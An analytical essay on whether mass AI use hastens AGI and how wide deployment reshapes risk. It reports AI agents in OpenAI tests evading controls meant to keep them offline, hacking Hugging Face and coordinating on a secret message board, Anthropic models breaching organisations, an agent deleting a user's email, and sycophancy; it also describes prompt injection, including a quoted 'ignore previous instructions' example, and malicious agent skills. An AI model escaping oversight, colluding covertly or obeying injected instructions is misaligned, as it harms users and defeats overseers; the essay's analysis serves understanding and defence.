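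The same year, Google trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines. In 2013 Adam Coates and colleagues trained one as large on three machines with graphics cards. Gamers had made this possible by paying for years of the cards' development and buying enough of them to keep prices low.

Gamers would have bought graphics cards whether AGI was ten years away or a thousand, so although their purchases helped AI progress, they are not evidence that AGI is near. Phones have not helped in a similar way, because their neural chips mainly run small models that developers have already trained, and laboratories now train frontier models on chips designed for data centres.

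### Idle phones as a training network

Phones can train a model together if it is small enough. In *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (2018), Hard and colleagues at Google described a model that suggests the next word, which about 1.5 million phones helped train while idle, charging and on an unmetered connection. Each phone adjusted its copy of the model using its owner's typing, then sent the adjustments to Google's servers, which averaged them. The model had only 1.4 million parameters, so at 4 bytes per parameter, a phone uploading at 10 Mbit/s could send a full set of adjustments in about 5 seconds.

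A frontier model may have a trillion parameters. At 2 bytes each, one uncompressed update is 2 TB. Uploading it at 10 Mbit/s takes about 18 days. If training needed 100,000 updates (an invented but plausible number), the uploads alone would take about 5,000 years.

Engineers can reduce the traffic with DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind in which each group of machines trains by itself for perhaps 500 steps before sharing its results. This cuts the 5,000 years to about ten, and storing each value in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts it further, to two and a half.

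But each group still has to hold the whole model. If every phone had 4 GB to spare, storing the parameters alone would take 500 phones, and training requires several times more memory. The phones in a group would also have to exchange intermediate results continually over home connections, and DiLoCo does not remove that need.

Even with perfect connections, matching OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 would take about 870 million phones running day and night, or 2.6 billion if they were available for eight hours a day. This assumes that a phone can sustain 2 trillion useful calculations per second. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion, as many as 500 phones.

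Projects that train models over the internet use powerful graphics cards instead. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used by the largest of these projects was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but was still about a thousand times smaller. If both rates continued, the projects would catch up in roughly five years, but that is a long time to sustain 20-fold growth, and they would need far more data-centre chips than volunteers are likely to own. Linking several large data centres by fast cable is a more realistic way to spread out training, and it helps the companies that already have data centres.

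### Memory chips and building sites

Phones and data centres compete for memory. Manufacturers have moved production towards AI data centres, which pay better, according to ChannelNews' *Les smartphones également frappés de plein fouet*. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that memory costs rose by around 350% in a year. Phone makers shipped 255 million handsets in the third quarter of 2026, down 22%, the largest drop IDC has recorded. PC shipments also fell by about a fifth. IDC expects no recovery before 2028.

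Phones could take a lot of memory away from AI research. An extra 4 GB in each of those 255 million phones would add up to about a billion gigabytes, as much as 13 million H100s contain. This comparison overstates the phones' effect, because the faster memory in an H100 takes up more factory capacity per gigabyte. In practice, data centres are outbidding phone makers for memory, so the growth of cloud AI is holding back AI on devices much more than the reverse.

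Local opposition to noise, water use and the prospect of higher electricity bills also delays data centres. Data Center Watch, a project that follows these disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Companies can often build elsewhere, so research probably loses more time than computing capacity. Suppliers can cause delays too. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

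### Use on the device and use in the cloud

When a phone sorts its owner's photos, the owner pays nothing beyond the price of the phone, and the developer usually sees neither the photos nor the owner's corrections. Apple, for example, has said that it doesn't train its foundation models on users' private data or their interactions. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home may never pay its developer.

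AI features can help sell phones, and a phone maker can spend the profit on research. Running these features on the phone also saves some computing power in data centres, although the requests a phone can handle mostly need little of it. Both effects are small compared with the effect of a business paying for millions of requests to a cloud model. The AI in a doorbell therefore does very little to bring AGI closer, even if the same household's ChatGPT subscription does a bit more.

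### How much sooner AGI might come

Nobody knows how much computing power AGI requires, so the time saved can only be a rough guess. Suppose AGI takes 1,000 times as much effective computing power as developers use today, a measure that counts better methods as well as more and better chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Its electrical capacity roughly tripled each year, so expansion accounts for a factor of about three and better chips for a factor of about 1.3. Epoch AI estimates that better methods add a further factor of six a year.

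| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to 1,000-fold | Years to 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 24-fold | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Spending stays flat | 8-fold | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Spending stays flat and methods improve half as much | 4-fold | 5.0 | 10.0 |

The last row accounts for researchers having fewer chips for the experiments that produce better methods. On these assumptions, continued growth in spending brings AGI one to three years closer if AGI requires a 1,000-fold increase, and two to six years closer if it requires a million-fold increase.

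Mass use explains only part of the investment in large models, because investors were funding them before ChatGPT had any customers. Extra chips would also help less if AGI depends on an idea nobody has had yet, although they would let researchers test more ideas.

### Limits around 2030

Some people who expect AGI soon argue that it will probably arrive by about 2030 or else take much longer. They reason that AI has improved quickly because computing power and the number of researchers have both multiplied year after year, and that both must keep multiplying to sustain that pace. Each multiplication costs more than the last, and around 2030 companies would run short of money, electricity, chip factories and skilled staff.

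The four companies' spending would approach the limit quickly if it kept growing by 77% a year. It would rise from about $730 billion in 2026 to more than $7 trillion in 2030, which is 6% of the world's current annual output.

Existing plans imply slower growth. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, 37% more than in 2026. Bank of America estimates that the big data-centre companies will spend up to $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That would leave them about $163 billion short of cash. Five large technology companies had already issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's commitment of about $50 billion for computing power in 2026 was triple its budget for the previous year, but it would need to increase spending by only about 65% a year to spend $856 billion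 by the end of 2030.

If spending levelled off in 2030, better chips and methods could still increase effective computing power at least fourfold a year for a while, on the assumptions above. AI that does research could also make up for a shortage of researchers. The argument therefore supports giving each year after 2030 a lower chance of AGI than the years just before it, but not ruling those later years out.

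Revenue could push the limit back, but ordinary subscriptions would not push it far. If all 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT paid $20 a month, OpenAI would collect $288 billion a year, about 4% of that $7 trillion. To keep spending growing at its recent pace, AI companies would need customers to pay them for a large share of the world's work.

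## How the spread changes the risks

Wide use can make AI more or less dangerous even if it has no effect on when AGI arrives. Some risks depend mainly on the most capable system. If a laboratory builds a model that can break into almost any computer, the danger begins with the first copy. Other risks depend on how many copies are running, who controls them and what they can reach. Suppose a chat assistant gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million. If each user has one conversation a day, that happens about once every three years with a thousand users and about a thousand times a day with a billion.

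Some risks exist only because AI has spread into phones, cars and homes, such as someone tricking a personal assistant into leaking its owner's files. Others would remain even if every AI feature in those places stopped working, because a laboratory could still lose control of its best model. The most serious incidents with AI agents in 2026 would have happened without AI in everyday devices.

### Incidents that began in laboratories

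In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model used only inside the company. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking skills while they ran with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems.

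OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents did between July 7 and July 13. Their 91-page analysis focuses on a secret message board that the agents used to work together, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. So the number of copies mattered here too, but OpenAI ran all of them itself.

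At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported. The tests dated back to April. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters.

These incidents are good evidence that a model can do harm outside a laboratory before anyone releases it, but not that AI in consumer devices is dangerous. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* even claims that the safeguards on the company's public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That is the company's own assessment, and flagging helps only if someone responds. In the weeks before the breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

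Rules that apply only when a company releases a product would not have covered any of this. An essay on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, makes the same criticism of government licensing for new models, arguing that some of the most serious future risks may come from systems that companies use internally.

Some arguments about AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, involve everyday devices. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales describes one in which AI systems become more capable than humans in many fields and might also outnumber them, if companies embed them widely in phones, computers, TVs and cars. Most of the AI in those devices today could not contribute to a takeover. A network that recognises a phone owner's face cannot plan or act, however many copies exist. The argument depends on general-purpose agents that can act through the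 devices. The Hugging Face incident suggests that such agents can cooperate in large numbers, but whether they would ever do so through household devices is conjecture.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model in its own data centre can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. It can't do any of these things with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Users can also retrain their copy until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

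Dangerous abilities would spread even if nobody published a model's parameters, because training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write this as

p = f(i)

where p is a model's performance, i is the money its developer spends on computing power for training, and f improves over time. The improvement has two effects. Reaching a fixed level of performance takes less money each year, which they call the access effect. A fixed sum also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect. In one of their examples, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

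Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous abilities to appear first in models from the biggest spenders, then at smaller companies, and eventually among individuals. By then the biggest spenders will usually have more capable models, especially if they have also increased their budgets. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, a dangerous ability that cost $1 billion to reach at first would cost about $4.6 million after three years and $130,000 after five, even if chips got no cheaper. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, others can use its abilities without waiting for the cost to fall, because they don't have to train it themselves.

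Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, used a similar argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) to criticise plans for keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed tracking advanced chips, guarding parameters against theft, and building safeguards into models. Toner replied that a policy aimed at the frontier needs different tools from one aimed at a fixed level of ability. Training a frontier model can take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so governments have some hope of controlling who does it. But she considers export controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight graphics cards in a basement, and models with a fixed level of ability will eventually run on such hardware.

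Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that real nuclear controls took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were enforceable partly because bombs depend on enriched uranium, but once people can download software, there is no similar material to restrict.

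Toner calls the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and she wants society to use it to prepare. For hacking, that could mean training the operators of power and water systems, building defensive tools with the best models, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biology, it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and watching for outbreaks. She offers these as sketches because she is not an expert in either field.

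*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI ability at a given level of spread. One attraction of adaptation is that it leaves good uses alone, while restrictions on a model block those too.

The buffer may be short, since open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in hacking ability in mid-2026. Models that run on phones lag further behind, but this offers no extra protection because an attacker can rent a server to run a larger one. Four months is enough time for engineers to find and repair many faults in a web browser, but not to replace the control equipment in a country's power stations, some of which stays in service for decades.

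A buffer can also disappear without warning. Toner worries that someone may find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark when it ran with software features that OpenAI had designed, which shows how this could happen.

Delaying open releases and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier both lengthen the buffer. Withholding a model helps only if defenders learn what it can do, so Pilz and colleagues want large developers to share that information with governments. Defenders might also use the better models themselves. *To defend against malicious AI* (2025), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls for AI that learns what normal activity looks like on a network and reacts to anything unusual before a person notices.

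Pilz and colleagues see two limits to using better AI to defend against attacks made with weaker AI. Some fields favour the attacker. For example, even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. The defenders' lead also shrinks when the best models can hardly improve at a task, because everyone else catches up.

Researchers have measured the spread of abilities fairly well, but they can only forecast how much harm will follow. Toner cites OpenAI's assessment, from around the start of 2025, that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Making a weapon also takes materials and equipment, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that controlling laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders could stop attackers even if the knowledge is widely available. The AI already in phones adds little to this danger because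 models small enough to run on a phone are too weak to be an attacker's first choice.

### Agents with access to a person's accounts

An agent with access to something valuable can do harm even if it is not especially capable. OpenClaw, which became popular in early 2026, is free software that turns a language model into a personal assistant on the user's computer. It remembers earlier conversations, runs programs and uses websites, and it can read and send messages if the user connects their accounts. The model often runs in a data centre, but the assistant works with the user's own files and passwords.

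Its best-known weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. *ClawKeeper* (2026), which proposes protections for OpenClaw, gives the example of a chat message that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send out a private key, a file the agent's owner uses to log in to other computers. This works because a language model takes in the owner's request and the attacker's message as one sequence of text, and nothing in the text reliably shows which parts to obey. Developers train models to resist such instructions, which makes attacks fail more often but does not stop all of them.

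Simon Willison has pointed out that stealing data this way requires an agent with access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An assistant that manages email has all three, and removing any of them makes it much less useful.

Users can also add "skills" to OpenClaw, which are packages of instructions and code that other people share, many of them on a site called ClawHub. *Trojan's Whisper* (2026) cites a survey of 31,132 skills for AI agents in which 26.1% had at least one vulnerability, meaning a weakness that an attacker could use. Someone who installed five of these skills at random would have a 78% chance of getting at least one with a vulnerability, though popular skills may be safer than average. Criminals have already used skills for attacks. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites research by the security company Trend Micro on malicious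 OpenClaw skills that spread Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs.

Other skills leak secrets because they are carelessly written. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites the security firm Snyk, which found more than 280 skills that exposed personal information or the keys to online services. The paper also cites a February 2026 *Business Insider* article about an accident with no attacker involved. A director of AI alignment at Meta, whose field is making AI do what people intend, had to run to her Mac mini when OpenClaw was deleting her email.

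The largest collection of complaints is in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026). Its researchers found 162 posts about security among more than 25,000 from OpenClaw communities on Reddit. They added 180 specific problems reported on GitHub, a software development site. They identified 521 weaknesses of 59 types, mostly poor access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection and unsafe running of commands. They concluded that these formed a pattern rather than being isolated bugs, because OpenClaw repeatedly accepted information and requests that it should have checked.

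Fewer than 1% of the posts were about security. Either few users had security problems or few noticed them, and none of these counts shows how many people lost money or data. There is strong evidence that personal agents have serious weaknesses and that criminals exploit them, but little evidence about the total damage.

This risk exists without further progress towards AGI, and it grows with the number of users and the access each one grants. Many users can't judge what they are granting, which is why there are guides such as *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026). A more capable model may be harder to fool, but its owner will probably trust it with more. OpenAI's "dots" could bring agents to far more people than OpenClaw did, but a company that runs agents centrally can watch for attacks and fix a flaw for every customer at once.

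### One model in many products

Central control also means a mistake can reach every customer at once. For example, the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter people reached users around the world at the same time.

Shared failures can be worse than the same number of separate ones. Suppose that 100 hospitals use AI to decide which patients to see first, and each system has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the hospitals use unrelated systems, about one fails each year and its neighbours can take its patients. If they all use one model with one flaw, nothing happens in most years, but about once a century all 100 fail together. Both cases average one failure a year, but in the second no neighbouring hospital can help.

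Ordinary software has already failed like this. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. Any program that many organisations depend on, including a language model, could fail in the same way.

A shared model also makes attacks easier to repeat. Hidden instructions that work on one copy will probably work on another, so an attacker can test them privately before sending them to thousands of people. Buying from different brands may not help much. Siri on an iPhone and Google's own app both depend on Gemini technology, though differences in version, settings and safeguards make it less likely that both would fail together.

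Pilz and colleagues think leading companies may entrench themselves by building their models into services people already use, because that makes switching harder. If so, the number of separate models behind everyday products could stay small even as the number of products grows. Open-weight models tend to increase the number of separate models, since firms can choose and modify their own, but then no company can repair all the copies when somebody finds a flaw. A policy that reduces one of these risks is likely to increase the other.

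The evidence for AI so far consists of mild cases like the flattery. Experience with other software makes it reasonable to infer that AI could fail catastrophically across many products at once, but this is still conjecture.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People might also lose control of their societies through ordinary use of AI, without an attack or dramatic failure. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this "gradual disempowerment". They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people to work, create and take part. If AI does these things instead, institutions will have less reason to look after human interests.

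No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. A company replaces staff because its rivals have done so and their costs have fallen. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less need to consider workers' interests. AI-made books, videos and conversation then shape what voters want, including how much they are willing to hand over to AI. Each change makes the next one easier. The argument depends on adoption, since even a very capable model would have no such effect if nobody used it.

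*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found signs that an assistant had distorted the user's view of reality in 0.048% of real chatbot conversations, and signs that it had led the user to act in ways that were not really their own in 0.018%. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Software development made up about 40% of use and carried very little of the risk.

Those rates are tiny, but for an assistant that has 100 million conversations a day, they come to about 48,000 daily conversations with a distorted view of reality and 18,000 with distorted action. If use grows tenfold and the rates stay the same, both numbers grow tenfold. The figures depend on judging a person's state of mind from a chat, and they can't show whether a friend or a website would have misled the same person. They also concern individuals, which is very different from the loss of human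 influence over whole economies and states. There is no comparable measurement of that loss.

Tom Davidson, who modelled how quickly AI might take over human jobs, doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the most convincing versions either require misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its owners don't share, or end with a small group of humans holding power. If AI systems do what their owners want, people can have AI invest their money and advise them on politics, and can change course when they dislike the results. He finds the idea useful mainly for thinking about how power might become concentrated.

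Supporters reply that obedient AI doesn't solve the problem of competition. The head of a company may see that handing decisions to AI is bad for society and still do it, because a company that refuses will lose to one that doesn't. They also doubt that legal ownership guarantees control. British tax officials, for example, still collect money in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it.

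The comparison with kings may favour the critics, because the history is closer to a series of violent takeovers than to a gradual loss of power. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed, and later British monarchs gave up their remaining powers with those examples in mind.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader objection of this kind to both Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Kasirzadeh describes smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption building up until society collapses, and compares this to a frog staying in slowly heating water. Jedlička replies that people, unlike the frog, interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He argues that both scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Local opposition to data centres is a small example of the feedback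 he thinks they leave out.

Jedlička doesn't find this reassuring. He thinks fear of AGI could itself cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity", perhaps before AGI exists. If he is right, the visible spread of AI could be dangerous partly because people take it as a sign that AGI is coming, whether or not they are correct.

### Releasing AI step by step

The spread of AI may also make people safer by giving them practice with it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it lets people experience the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. OpenAI's policy is to release successive systems and learn from each one, which it calls "iterative deployment".

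The policy depends on how AI progresses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that if AGI arrived in one jump, the way to learn about safety would be to treat today's models as more dangerous than they look. The company now expects the first AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. This expectation is close to Christiano's view of AI progress. If Yudkowsky is right that a small technical advance could have an enormous effect, experience with earlier systems might teach people very little about the system that follows the advance.

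Developers do learn some things from releasing a product. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery, which became obvious once the public used the model. Researchers identified many of the weaknesses of personal agents within months of OpenClaw becoming popular, though some of them were discovered through harm to its users.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small internal trial of a model that could work on one problem for a long time. Staff with limited access to the model saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The company says the experience supports iterative deployment, but a small internal trial is better evidence for trying a model out in stages than for giving one to the public. On July 20, 2026, the day it published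 this account, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objects that the company's account of iterative deployment favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He also accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. In 2019 the company held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it in stages. Brundage regards that staged release as an early example of iterative deployment, not as a mistake that the policy corrected.

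OpenAI's text has changed since it first appeared. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi quotes an earlier version that described the caution of the GPT-2 period as "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems. In the later version, OpenAI calls it "outsized caution", says that safety lessons come from it, and adds that the company "initially" didn't release the model.

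Another objection is that familiarity makes people complacent. Each release that does no great harm makes the next one feel safer, but a run of safe releases is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if each release had the same 14% chance of causing a disaster, a run of 20 without one would still happen about one time in twenty. Newer models are also more capable, so the chance may be rising. Nobody has shown that everyday use of AI makes people careless about more advanced systems, but the warning signs that OpenAI missed before July suggest that even specialists can get used to small failures.

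When a company launches a better product, its rivals also have reason to hurry their own, as Epoch AI suspects OpenAI did with GPT-5. Revenue from each product helps to pay for the next, so a release policy meant to give society time can also reduce that time. The size of this effect depends on how much sooner mass use brings AGI, which nobody knows.

Gradual release also prepares the public only for what companies release. People who use ChatGPT every day learn about its mistakes, but they learn little about a research model that OpenAI runs with fewer safeguards on its own computers.

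Frequent releases can also make AI harder to regulate. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If new versions kept arriving every seven weeks, a regulator who took a year to study one and write rules for it would finish about seven versions behind.
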